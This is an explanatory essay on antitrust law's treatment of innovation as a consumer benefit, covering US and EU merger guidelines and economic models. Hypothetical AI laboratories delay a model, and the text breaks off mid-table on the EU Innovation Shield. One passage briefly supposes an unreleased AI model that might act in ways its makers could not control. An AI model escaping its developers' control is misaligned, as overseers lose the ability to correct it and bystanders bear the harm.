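# Antitrust's presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers, and the problem of dangerous innovation

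## What does antitrust protect, and why does it count innovation?

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, keeps companies from weakening the competition among them. It covers agreements between competitors, mergers, and the methods a dominant company uses to keep others out of its market. Weaker competition hurts buyers most visibly through higher prices, but officials and courts also count lower quality, less choice and slower progress toward new products as harms. They count slower progress because of a working assumption that more and faster innovation is good for consumers, which can be called the innovation presumption.

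For most products, few people would dispute that faster innovation benefits consumers. This presumption is harder to apply to technologies that may seriously harm people, including people who never buy them. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence argue that certain systems should arrive later than competition would bring them, or only after there are ways to make them safe. Antitrust lawyers, however, learn to treat that kind of delay as a harm.

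### The statutes

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce", so it covers only conduct on which two or more parties agree. A company that decides on its own to slow its research does not violate section 1, but companies that agree to slow down together may. A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for a person. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, but exempts some whose benefits consumers share.

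Section 2 applies to a single company that monopolizes a market or tries to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), holding a monopoly is illegal only if the company has also shut out rivals by means other than a better product or sharper business sense.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" means that merger review involves forecasting. Companies must report large deals to the government and wait before closing them, so officials usually judge a merger before it has had any effect. The EU's Merger Regulation requires the European Commission to block mergers that would significantly impede effective competition.

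In the United States, antitrust law is enforced by the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. An official who thinks an agreement between companies is wise can decline to sue over it, but the companies' customers can still sue.

### Per se rule and rule of reason

Judges have long read section 1 narrowly, since any contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw a great deal of ordinary business. In *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the statute forbids only "undue" restraints, and that courts normally use the rule of reason to decide which restraints are undue. The test is meant to distinguish restraints that harm the consumer from those that stimulate competition "in the consumer's best interest".

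The Federalist Society's *NCAA v. Alston and the Future of Antitrust* describes the rule of reason as a three-step test. First, the plaintiff must show that the conduct harms competition. The defendant can then point to procompetitive benefits, meaning ways the restraint makes the market work better for buyers. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would achieve the same benefits.

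In the Alston litigation, for example, college athletes challenged the rules by which the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and its conferences capped what schools could offer them. The trial judge found that without the caps schools would have competed by offering more, and the NCAA hardly disputed it. The NCAA argued instead that unpaid athletes gave viewers a product distinct from professional sport. The judge found the evidence for this thin, but accepted that unlimited cash might blur the distinction, and so left in place the caps on payments unrelated to education. The judge struck down the caps on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and tutoring, because nobody would confuse these with a professional salary. The Supreme Court upheld the result.

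The NCAA's defence was a claim about what buyers wanted, but the harm fell on athletes and the supposed benefit went to viewers. Some outside parties argued that a court should never weigh harm in one market against benefits in another. The athletes had not raised this point, and the justices expressed no view on it. Anyone who hopes to justify a restraint by its benefits to people outside the market has to answer a harder version of the same question.

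Under the per se rule, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing the justification for them. Price fixing among competitors is the standard example. The justices in Alston described the rule as a tool for cases where courts have "considerable experience" with a type of restraint and can predict that it would be struck down in all or almost all instances. The rule provides certainty, but it can also prohibit agreements that do good. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*, point out that under a 1940 Supreme Court precedent, an agreement between competitors could raise consumer welfare and still be illegal. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as Alcoa, that some contracts that restrict competition are unlawful "no matter how beneficent they may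 be".

### Consumer welfare

Both tests depend on a view of what competition is for. Since the late 1970s, the dominant view has been the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct by its effect on buyers through price, output, quality, choice and innovation. Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a judge, made the case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). A year later, the Supreme Court cited Bork and called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription", according to the American Action Forum's *Why the Consumer Welfare Standard Is the Backbone of Antitrust Policy*.

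Bork was not very clear about what he meant by consumer welfare. Glick and colleagues find several definitions in his writing, and report that most readers settle on consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid for a product minus what they do pay. Suppose a hundred people subscribe to a service at $20 a month, its two suppliers merge, the price rises to $30, and forty people cancel. The sixty who stay lose a total of $600 a month, which the supplier gains. The forty who leave lose whatever the service was worth to them above $20, and nobody gains that value. Deadweight loss is this second loss plus the profit the supplier gives up on the cancelled sales.

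That sum leaves out innovation. A better product makes buyers willing to pay more, which shifts the demand curve, and Glick and colleagues note that Bork's simplified analysis omits such shifts. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2023) offers a version of the welfare test that includes them. He says the test is best stated as a policy of encouraging markets toward "maximum sustainable output", where output can mean quantity, quality or "unrestrained innovation". Under this definition, an agreement to innovate less restricts output, as a cartel's production quota does.

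The neo-Brandeisians, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, oppose the consumer welfare standard and want antitrust to return to older aims such as protecting small business and dispersing private power. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called the conflicting versions of the consumer welfare label a distraction. Under the main alternative, courts would consider only whether conduct damages the competitive process, on the ground that Congress has already decided that competition leads to good results. This dispute is little help to someone who wants a technology to arrive more slowly, because both sides count innovation among the good results, and a judge who looks only at the process has less reason to ask whether a particular result was good.

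### How innovation joined the list

The idea that monopoly dulls invention is as old as the antitrust statutes. *Antitrust For Innovation* (Gilbert and Melamed, 2024) cites Representative George Fithian, who read out a passage in the 1890 debates on how monopoly deadens the incentive to improve, and Representative Guy Helvering, who told the House in 1914 that monopoly "is fatal to invention". The idea had almost no effect for decades. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, it did not discuss any harm to innovation in oil refining.

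In the most famous judicial remark on the subject, Hand wrote in Alcoa that many people believe unchallenged economic power "deadens initiative", that immunity from competition is "a narcotic", and that rivalry stimulates industrial progress. Hand offered this as a reason for having the law and did not ask whether Alcoa itself had been sluggish. The company had stimulated demand for aluminium and opened new uses for it. Hand was willing to assume that everything Alcoa claimed for itself was true, but ruled against it because Congress had not asked courts to distinguish good trusts from bad ones. Hand also thought that judging whether a monopolist had been inventive enough would take constant supervision that courts could not provide.

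By the 1980s antitrust officials saw research as something companies compete in directly. William Baxter, another former head of the Antitrust Division, argued in 1985 that competition matters as much in research and development as in any other commercial activity. If nearly every laboratory in a field joined one venture, Baxter reasoned, all of them would get whatever it discovered, so none would gain much by discovering something first or lose much by failing to. Lawyers now call rivalry in research "innovation competition", to distinguish it from rivalry in selling existing products. Congress worried that antitrust law would discourage useful joint research. In the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, it guaranteed that courts would judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limited the damages they could face.

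Merger policy was the last part of antitrust to treat innovation as something to protect. The Justice Department's guidelines of 1968, 1982 and 1984 mentioned technological change only as a complication in defining the market. Innovation was, as Gilbert and Melamed put it, "an input into antitrust analysis, but not an output". A footnote in the 1992 guidelines acknowledged that sellers with market power might also compete less on quality, service or innovation. A year later the department challenged the sale of General Motors' heavy-transmission business to ZF Friedrichshafen, partly because competition between the two had driven improvements. By 1995 officials also meant to protect the speed of research. That year, the two federal agencies' guidelines on licensing intellectual property described a market for research itself, in which a monopolist could "retard the pace of research and development".

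Courts have been slower. As of 2024, according to Gilbert and Melamed, judges had condemned monopolists under section 2, but never explicitly because of the effect on innovation. Some critics thought courts were already giving harm to innovation too much weight. In *Monopolization, Innovation, and Consumer Welfare*, Lopatka and Page (2001) complained that courts invoked it to make defendants justify themselves before plaintiffs had proved anything. They wanted anyone who predicts a distant injury to give a credible account of specific harm, supported by evidence. That demand is fair, and it would apply as much to a company that defends a delay by pointing to distant dangers as to a plaintiff who complains of lost inventions.

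### What the presumption claims

The economist and lawyer Jonathan Baker states the presumption more openly than most. In *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (2007), he writes that his whole discussion rests on "a presumption that more innovation is good for society", and he gives two reasons for it. First, innovation is one of the main things that determine how well people live from one generation to the next. Second, economists who study individual projects routinely find that society gains far more from them than the innovating firm does, because competition forces producers to share the gains with buyers and other firms learn from what they see. In Baker's example, if a lemonade stand finds a better way to squeeze lemons, rival stands and makers of frozen juice and juicing equipment can all build on it.

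Baker admits one exception, that firms may put too much effort into innovating, but regards it as a theoretical possibility. The leading example is a wasteful patent race, in which several firms spend heavily on an invention that only one of them can own. In the models, this happens when the winner profits mainly by taking customers from rivals and does little to enlarge the market. The waste comes from duplicated effort, and the invention is still worth having. Baker does not list inventions that injure bystanders as an exception, but the conclusion does not quite rule out such a case, since it concerns "broad regulatory policies promoting innovation" and is compatible with a bad result in a particular case. Baker also considers agreements among rivals not to do research a proper target for antitrust when they have "no legitimate justification", but leaves open what a legitimate one would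 be.

People often combine three separate claims: that competition increases innovation, that innovation increases welfare, and that faster innovation is better than slower innovation.

Since the 1940s, economists have argued over whether competition increases innovation, and nearly all of Baker's essay is about that question. The answer matters a great deal for antitrust policy, but we can't use it to judge whether a given innovation is worth having, because if competition speeds up invention, it speeds up harmful invention too.

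Baker spends a single paragraph on the claim that innovation raises welfare. The evidence in that paragraph concerns averages and typical projects, and it is a strong guide to typical projects. It is a much weaker guide to a technology unlike those economists have measured, especially one whose main harms would fall on outsiders.

Baker writes of "more" innovation and does not argue separately that earlier innovation is better. Others include that claim in their analysis. Gilbert and Melamed, for instance, count it as a harm of some mergers that losing one potential innovator may lengthen the wait until someone succeeds. This is clearly right for a product that does good from its first day. If a drug would save a thousand lives a year, a year's delay would mean a thousand more deaths. But the reasoning holds only if the product would do more good than harm at the earlier date. A technology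 might do more harm than good until certain safeguards exist, and someone who believes that can accept that innovation raises welfare but deny that sooner is better.

### Two laboratories and a year's delay

Suppose two laboratories (companies that build the most capable AI models) each sell a subscription for $20 a month. Each has a much more capable model nearly ready and holds it back for a year.

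Section 1 applies only if the two companies agreed on this, rather than each deciding alone. If they did agree, an antitrust lawyer would say that subscribers spent a year paying the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them, which is effectively a price rise. The lawyer would add that neither company still had to fear the other launching first, and that antitrust exists to preserve that pressure. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made a similar complaint in September 2026. They accused the four companies of agreeing to slow their AI development and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to any one company slowing down by itself.

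A researcher who studies the risks of AI may see the same year of delay as a gain. Perhaps the new model would have helped criminals hack hospitals, or acted in ways its makers could not control, and the laboratories used the year to test it and build defences. Advocates of differential technological development propose this order, with protections developed before risky capabilities. Much of the harm avoided would have fallen on people who were not the laboratories' customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. The researcher would still want to know whether the laboratories used the year well, and whether a third laboratory released its own model in the meantime. The lawyer would ask why neither laboratory was willing to wait alone if the danger was real.

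## Is faster innovation usually good for consumers?

Faster innovation is usually good for consumers. Economists have good evidence that research benefits society by several times its cost, and fairly good evidence that competition pushes companies to improve, though they disagree about what happens when research rivals merge. This evidence is much less useful for judging a technology that would probably do good but has a small chance of doing enormous harm.

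### Arrow and Schumpeter

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company that faces competition. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year from its product and could earn $15 million from a better one. The better product would add only $5 million, because it would replace the old one. A newcomer with no sales would gain the full $15 million. If development costs the equivalent of $8 million a year, only the newcomer would develop the better product.

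Economists call this the replacement effect. According to Baker, it is probably strongest when the new product would completely displace the old one and the monopolist does not expect anyone else to invent it soon. A monopolist who does expect a challenger compares $15 million with what would be left after the challenger's launch, and may decide to hurry. It may even innovate mainly to discourage others from trying.

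Joseph Schumpeter had argued twenty years earlier that large companies were responsible for much of the progress in living standards. He described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new technologies repeatedly displace established companies. Katz and Shelanski, in *“Schumpeterian” Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets*, explain that companies in such industries compete in succession for the whole market rather than simultaneously for shares of it. On this view, the prospect of high profits makes risky research worthwhile, and an official who attacks those profits may delay the next invention. Katz and Shelanski think antitrust should take this seriously, but they reject the conclusion that officials should leave innovative industries alone. A dominant company can stop this cycle of replacement by using its position to keep out the next challenger.

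Large companies also gain more from a cost saving because they can apply it to more units. A process that saves 10 cents a unit is worth $1 million a year to a company that sells ten million units a year, and $1,000 to one that sells ten thousand. Schumpeter believed that large companies could also finance research more easily, but Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks that argument is much weaker now that start-ups can raise venture capital.

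Shapiro thinks Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, and a little algebra helps to show why. A company's operating profit is its margin on each unit, M, times the number of units it sells, X. Call the values without the innovation M₀ and X₀, and let the innovation raise them by ΔM and ΔX. Profit then rises by:

X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX

A company might sell 100 units at a margin of $4 each if it doesn't innovate, and 150 units at a margin of $5 if it does. Innovating would raise its profit from $400 to $750. Of the extra $350, $100 comes from the higher margin on sales it would have made anyway, $200 from the old margin on new sales, and $50 from the higher margin on those new sales. A company with large existing sales gains more from a higher margin, which fits Schumpeter's argument. But if it already has most of the customers, it can't add many more, which is Arrow's point. M₀ and X₀, the company's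 margin and sales if it fails to innovate, could be much lower than today's if a rival succeeds instead.

Shapiro draws three principles from this. Companies innovate more when a better product can win or protect profitable sales (contestability), and when imitators can't quickly take away the reward (appropriability). They also innovate better when they can combine complementary assets (synergies). None of the three principles depends directly on the number of companies in the market.

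### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Howitt, Griffith and colleagues reported that the relationship between competition and innovation in industry data looks like an upside-down U, with innovation highest at a middling level of competition and lower at either extreme. In their model, competition encourages evenly matched companies to innovate, because pulling ahead lets them escape it. It discourages companies that have fallen behind, because catching up would only bring them into a market with thin profits.

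The paper measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins. Shapiro reports that margins averaged 4 percent and that innovation peaked where margins were about 5 percent. He doubts that this helps in judging mergers, because the study's industry categories are far broader than the markets antitrust deals with, and much of the theory behind the inverted U treats "more competition" as faster imitation. A merger instead removes an independent rival, without making patents stronger or copying harder.

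Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because innovation can lead to concentration. A company that invents something important may come to dominate its market. Katz and Shelanski (2006), in *Mergers and Innovation*, conclude from the mixed evidence that officials should not presume that greater concentration harms or helps research. They make an exception for mergers that create a monopoly, which they would presume harmful unless the companies can show otherwise. Shapiro would extend this presumption to any merger between two companies that are among a very few important research rivals.

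Shapiro also relies on evidence about how well companies are run. Among American concrete producers, average productivity is higher in local markets where plants are closer together and customers can switch more easily. A survey of managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in various industries found that bad management is more common where competition is weak. Shapiro counts improvements in how firms are run as innovation, and they matter a great deal to living standards, but they are only indirect evidence about races to invent something new.

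### Do mergers slow research?

Officials who review mergers face the narrower question of whether two companies working on similar inventions will do less research once they merge. In the model that Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017) present in *A simple model of mergers and innovation*, the merging companies always cut their research, other companies respond by doing more, and consumers always end up worse off.

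The reasoning resembles the usual explanation of why mergers raise prices. When two companies compete, one company's success takes profit from the other. Separate companies ignore that loss, but a merged company has to count it. Federico, Scott Morton and Shapiro (2019), in *Antitrust and Innovation*, propose measuring the effect with an "innovation diversion ratio". Suppose a new drug would earn its maker $100 million and cost the maker of an existing drug $70 million. The ratio is 70 percent, and if the two companies merge, it works like a 70 percent tax on developing the new drug.

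Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *The Innovation Theory of Harm*, object that Federico, Langus and Valletti's 2017 result assumes a merged company would split its research budget equally between its two teams. An equal split is best only if each team's returns diminish quickly enough as it spends more. Otherwise, the company may do better to put most of the money into one team and avoid paying twice for the same discovery.

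In Denicolò and Polo's example, an invention is worth €100 to whoever gets it, and each euro of research adds 1.25 percentage points to a team's chance of success, so certain success costs €80. If two rival companies both succeed, each expects €50. When the rivals behave alike, each spends €32 and has a 40 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. If they merge, their best plan is to close one team and spend €80 on the other, which makes the invention certain.

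A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose a team can buy a 40 percent chance of getting the invention for €28, and any further money is wasted. Two rivals would both go ahead, since each would win €32 on average. After a merger, a second team would add only €24 to the company's expected winnings, so the company would close it. The chance of getting the invention would fall from 64 percent to 40 percent. The merged company avoids duplication in both versions, but the remaining team can make good use of more money only in the original.

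In *Horizontal mergers and product innovation* (2018), Federico, Langus and Valletti added price competition to their analysis. A merged company can charge more for what it invents, which encourages research, but in their simulations this was outweighed by its desire to avoid taking sales from its own products. The simulations assumed that the merger brought no cost savings or knowledge sharing. Denicolò and Polo think sharing is often important, because two companies under one owner can both use a discovery that only one would otherwise have had. They also note that Federico, Langus and Valletti acknowledge the need for a stronger condition on research returns.

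In the 2019 paper, Federico and colleagues warn that research projects called wasteful because they are "duplicative" may simply be competing ones. Denicolò and Polo assume that one company ends up with the patent or that the two avoid competing on price, so buyers in their example are no better off when both teams succeed. If two rival drugs reached the market and did compete, patients would benefit from having both. Federico and colleagues also cite evidence that some pharmaceutical companies have bought and then shut down projects to develop drugs that threatened their own products.

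Both camps have interests at stake. Denicolò and Polo acknowledge funding from Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy, and Baker McKenzie, a law firm. Federico works for the European Commission, which had used similar reasoning in its decision on the merger of Dow and DuPont. Readers can still check the algebra, which supports the conclusion that a merger between close research rivals often reduces their incentive to innovate, though the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the research.

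All of these models assume that the invention is worth having, so a higher chance of success counts as a benefit. If the invention were dangerous, the same models would lead to different conclusions about mergers. A merger that reduced research might protect the public, while one that put all the money behind a single successful team might be worse than leaving the companies to compete.

### What society gets back from research

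Baker allowed that companies can spend too much on research, as in a wasteful patent race. Katz and Shelanski note that a company that finishes a drug one day before its rival may win a patent worth far more than the benefit to patients of getting the drug a day sooner. In such a case, a merger that slows innovation could make society as a whole better off. But the losses from these races fall mainly on the rival companies, and Katz and Shelanski point out that consumers almost always benefit from more research. A test that looks only at consumers would therefore tend to ignore these losses.

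Shapiro notes that when a company invents something others would later have invented independently, it contributes only the value of having the invention earlier. For example, if a company develops a drug that a rival would have produced two years later, its contribution is that patients get the drug two years sooner.

In practice, too little research seems to be a more common problem than too much. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) reviews several kinds of evidence, including a study by Zvi Griliches that found each dollar spent on developing hybrid corn produced about $7 of benefits. Across 37 industrial innovations in two later studies, the median return to society was 71 percent a year. These studies mostly covered successful inventions, so they may overstate the usual return on research.

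Another method compares companies' productivity with their own research spending and that of other companies. Jones and Summers report that a company's own return on research is most likely between 20 and 30 percent a year. Estimates of the additional benefit to other companies are usually positive but vary widely. These correlations may not reflect the effect of research, since companies in a promising field may both spend more and grow faster. Jones and Summers cite Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) as a study that tried to isolate that effect and found large social returns to additional business research.

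Jones and Summers also make their own calculation for the whole economy. One way to understand it is to imagine that the United States stops all research for a year, then resumes with the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of GDP. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, which makes it about 1.8 percent poorer in each following year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05 = 0.36, or 36 percent of one year's GDP. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research.

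This baseline assumes that research produces benefits immediately and accounts for all productivity growth. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the figure drops to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only when companies also invest in new equipment, including that cost lowers the figure to between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise it, because official statistics tend to understate improvements in products and GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer. Jones and Summers cite an estimate by William Nordhaus that gains in life expectancy were worth more to Americans each year than the measured growth in their consumption. Their conservative estimate is about $5 per dollar, and they think $10 or even $20 is plausible.

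These are average returns on all research. The return on one more dollar is harder to estimate, because extra researchers may duplicate existing work or find that the easy discoveries have already been made. Jones and Summers calculate that it ranges from $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how severe these problems are and how much each discovery helps with the next.

This is a strong argument against slowing innovation in general. On the baseline assumptions, pausing all research for a year would cost more than a third of a year's output. But the calculation is a poor guide to pausing one technology while other research continues, because it combines corn, computers and medicines in a single figure. Jones and Summers leave open which kinds of research produce most of the gain.

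The calculation by Jones and Summers also counts harm unevenly. They list the ways an innovation affects people other than the innovator: imitators and users benefit, later inventors may find their work easier or harder, and rivals lose customers or duplicate the research. The list omits accidents, pollution and deliberate misuse. Some of that harm still enters the totals indirectly, since a chemical leak that closes factories lowers GDP, and life expectancy figures reflect deaths in car crashes. The totals mostly omit damage without a market price, such as the loss of a wild species, and entirely omit disasters that haven't happened yet.

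### Averages and rare disasters

Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of producing a gain of 100 and a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 20,000. Its expected value is:

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = 99 − 200 = −101

On these numbers, society would be better off without the technology. Suppose an economist studies 50 independent technologies of this kind. There is a 61 percent chance that none has gone wrong, in which case the economist would find 50 gains of 100 and no losses, and could reasonably report that such technologies are very beneficial. In any sample of up to 68, it is more likely than not that none has gone wrong. With 500 cases, the average would be negative about 88 percent of the time, but nobody has 500 comparable examples of a truly new technology.

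Real evidence may be even less informative. Researchers tend to choose successes for case studies, and the data economists rely on cannot include a catastrophe large enough to end data collection.

The record is especially weak evidence for distinguishing small probabilities. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected value would be about +80, and the technology would be well worth having. Yet 50 successes in a row would be only about 1.6 times as likely with the safer technology as with the dangerous one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still put the chance of having the dangerous one at nearly 40 percent after those successes.

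The numbers in this example are invented, so they aren't evidence about any real technology. Anyone could condemn any invention by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a small probability. With a possible loss of 20,000, the answer depends on whether the chance of disaster is above or below about half a percent. Settling that requires evidence about the technology itself, such as how it fails in tests and whether the damage from a failure would spread beyond its users. Average returns to past research aren't enough.

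## How do merger guidelines turn slower innovation into a legal harm?

Officials compare what two companies would develop separately with what they would develop under one owner. If the merged company would drop or delay a new product to protect its existing sales, officials can treat the loss as harm to competition, even if no price rises. The United States, European Union and United Kingdom guidelines word this differently, but none includes a test of whether the product was worth having.

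Merger guidelines explain how an authority will judge deals. In the United States they don't bind the courts, though judges often cite them. The European Commission can't depart from its own guidelines without a justification.

### A merger between two laboratories

Suppose laboratory A could develop a new AI model at a cost of 60. The model would earn 100 before that cost, including 50 of profit that now goes to laboratory B. Alone, A ignores B's loss, gains 40 and goes ahead. If A and B merge, B's loss becomes the merged company's own:

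100 − 60 − 50 = −10

The company therefore drops the model. Federico and colleagues would say that the innovation diversion ratio is 50 percent.

The owners are better off by 10 without the model, but buyers lose whatever it would have been worth to them above its price. If the other 50 came from new customers and the model affected nobody else, society as a whole would be better off with the model as long as buyers gained more than 10. Under the consumer welfare standard, officials count the buyers' loss and don't subtract the owners' gain of 10 from it.

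The merged company might prefer to delay. Suppose B's current model will be nearly obsolete in a year, so launching then would cost B only 20. The company would gain 100 − 60 − 20 = 20 by launching late.

A merger is also most likely to stop a project when little money has been spent on it. If A had already spent 20 of the 60 before the merger, finishing would cost only 40 more and bring in a net 50, so the merged company would finish.

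Other laboratories can also change the result. If laboratory C is about to launch a similar model that will take the same 50 from B, the merged company can't protect those sales by holding back A's model. Even if competition from C cut the earnings of A's model to 80, launching it would bring a gain of 20. This is one reason officials count the rivals that would remain after a merger.

### The United States

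In their 1995 licensing guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined an "innovation market" as "research and development directed to particular new or improved goods or processes", together with close substitutes for that research. The agencies would define such a market only when they could link the ability to do the research to specialized assets or characteristics of particular firms. In one of the guidelines' examples, two metallurgy companies agree to license each other's future patents on a part for jet turbines. If few firms can work with the necessary materials, the agencies can examine competition to develop the part before anyone sells it.

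The 1995 guidelines were mainly about licences, but officials used the same idea in mergers. To apply it to A and B, they would find out who else has the computing power, data and staff to build a comparable model. If only one other laboratory does, the merger reduces the number of competitors in that research from three to two, and officials would worry that the merged company could slow the research down. The method's weakness is that it relies on counting competitors, which Katz and Shelanski distrust.

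The 2010 Horizontal Merger Guidelines, which Shapiro helped write as a Justice Department official, put more weight on incentives. Under section 6.4, officials could object if the merged company would put less effort into innovation than the two companies would have done separately. The company might drop a product already in development, most likely because it would take substantial revenue from the other merging company's products, or it might never start work on later products. Officials would therefore look closely at a merger between two of the very few firms best able to innovate in a particular direction. They would also consider whether the merger made new innovation possible by combining complementary skills.

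In the example, A's model is a product in development. It would take 50 in revenue from B, which gives the merged company a reason to stop developing it. Officials could start with that figure instead of a count of laboratories.

The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which replaced the agencies' 2010 text, deal with innovation mainly under Guideline 2, on mergers that eliminate substantial competition between the companies involved. A merged company may be less willing to start or finish work on products that would "cannibalize" its own sales. It may also have less reason to pursue disruptive innovation that threatens either company's business. The loss of A's model fits this description almost exactly.

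Other parts of the 2023 guidelines would apply if the laboratories were less alike. If A had not yet entered B's market, officials could object under Guideline 4 to the loss of a potential entrant. If B dominated the market and A was a small company that might one day threaten it, they could use Guideline 6, which covers mergers that entrench a dominant position.

Officials may not need to prove anything about the new model, because Guideline 1 contains a presumption against some mergers based on market shares. It applies, for instance, if the merged company would have more than 30 percent of the market and the merger would raise a standard concentration index by more than 100 points. The index is the sum of the squares of all companies' shares, so merging two companies with 20 percent each raises it by 40² − 20² − 20² = 800. If A and B had those shares of an AI market, the presumption would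 apply whether or not they planned to drop a model.

The 2023 guidelines date from the Biden administration, but in February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman appointed by President Trump, told staff that they remained in effect. He argued that enforcement needs stability and that agencies should rarely rewrite their guidelines wholesale.

### The European Union

On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines to replace those from 2004 and 2008. The new guidelines will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The 2004 guidelines already had a short paragraph on innovation, under which a merger between "two important innovators" could significantly impede competition. *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, by the law firm Houthoff, counts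 eight theories of harm in the draft, and slightly overstates the change when it says that some of them, including loss of innovation, previously existed only in the Commission's decisions.

The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), published for consultation in April, set out the new approach in detail. According to EUbusiness, the adopted version includes detailed guidance on innovation and investment, guidance on killer acquisitions, and an "Innovation Shield" for some deals. Its exact wording and thresholds may differ from the draft's.

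Under the draft, a merger may harm competition through the "discontinuation, delay or redirection" of a research project or an existing product. The Commission's officials could therefore object if the merged laboratory cancelled A's model or delayed it for a year to protect B's sales. They would have to show that the cancellation or delay significantly altered competition.

Redirection could include changes that people worried about AI risk would welcome. Suppose the merged laboratory moved A's researchers from the new model to work on preventing misuse of existing ones. The public might be safer, but the move would still redirect a competing project. Any safety gain would have to be considered separately, as a benefit of the merger.

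Simpson Thacher's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Control Guidelines* (2026) points out that a promise to keep both projects would not remove the concern by itself, because officials would also look at prices. One owner would set the price of both laboratories' models and have less reason to make them compete. The draft guidelines also mention delayed entry and lower quality as possible results.

In the draft, the European Commission takes a side in the economic dispute over mergers and research. Like Federico, Langus and Valletti, it doubts that higher prices would encourage enough research to make up for the loss of competition, and considers them "unlikely to offset the harm to consumers". If the merging companies want the Commission to count the shared discoveries that Denicolò and Polo emphasize, they have to present them as a benefit of the merger and support them with evidence.

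The Commission can also object to a merger before anyone knows what the new products will be, on the ground that it would cause a loss of what the draft calls "general innovation competition". Officials look at the companies' research staff, budgets, patents and past inventions, and at how many other companies have similar abilities. Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026) lists further signs of a company's competitive potential, including its internal targets for innovation and its access to data and technology. Two AI laboratories that planned to merge could therefore face an objection even if neither had a particular model in development.

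A company can also count as an important innovative force because it has innovated quickly in the past or has a record of disruptive work. A merger that would eliminate such a company looks more harmful. Someone worried about dangerous innovation might see the same record as a reason for caution, particularly if the company has released products faster than it could test them.

The draft treats investment separately. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* explains that a merger may cause harm if a company cancels, shrinks, delays or redirects an investment project, possibly even when the companies' products don't overlap. If A and B had each planned a large data centre to outdo the other, officials could object to the merged company building only one, even if work on the next model continued.

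### Killer acquisitions

Suppose A is a start-up with no other business, and B buys it to keep the model off the market. B would lose 50 if the model were released, and A's owners expect to gain 40 from it. If B pays 45 for A and closes the project, A's owners get 5 more than they expected, and B pays 5 less than it would have lost. Customers would have preferred to have the model, but they have no say in the deal.

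The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) describes killer acquisitions as takeovers in which the buyer may be trying to shut down a product or technology that a rival is developing. The EU draft also covers takeovers in which the buyer closes its own project and keeps the one it bought.

The best-known evidence comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma compared what happened to drug projects after they were bought by companies with and without an overlapping drug, meaning one that treated the same kind of condition through the same biological mechanism. Buyers with an overlapping drug were less likely to continue the project, especially if they faced little competition or their own patent was far from expiring. The economists estimated that 5.3 to 7.4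 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Such deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which US companies have to report a merger.

Companies abandon drug projects for many reasons, including evidence that a drug is ineffective or unsafe. Comparing buyers that sell a similar drug with buyers that don't helps separate these reasons from a motive to protect profits, because a drug isn't obviously more likely to be unsafe when its buyer sells a similar one. A buyer that knows the field might notice a failing drug sooner, but that would not easily explain why the difference between the two groups is larger when the buyer has more profit to protect.

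The study is therefore good evidence that some companies buy projects to stop them. It is weaker evidence about the total effect on innovation, since the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to found start-ups. It also can't show how common the practice is among AI companies, which often buy start-ups for their staff.

### The Innovation Shield

The Innovation Shield protects certain mergers from objections. It applies to deals involving a small innovative company or a research project with competitive potential. If a deal meets the conditions, the Commission will "in principle" find no harm to competition under any theory. The April draft set these conditions:

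| Where the companies' work meets | Conditions for protection |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, including in closely related markets | None |
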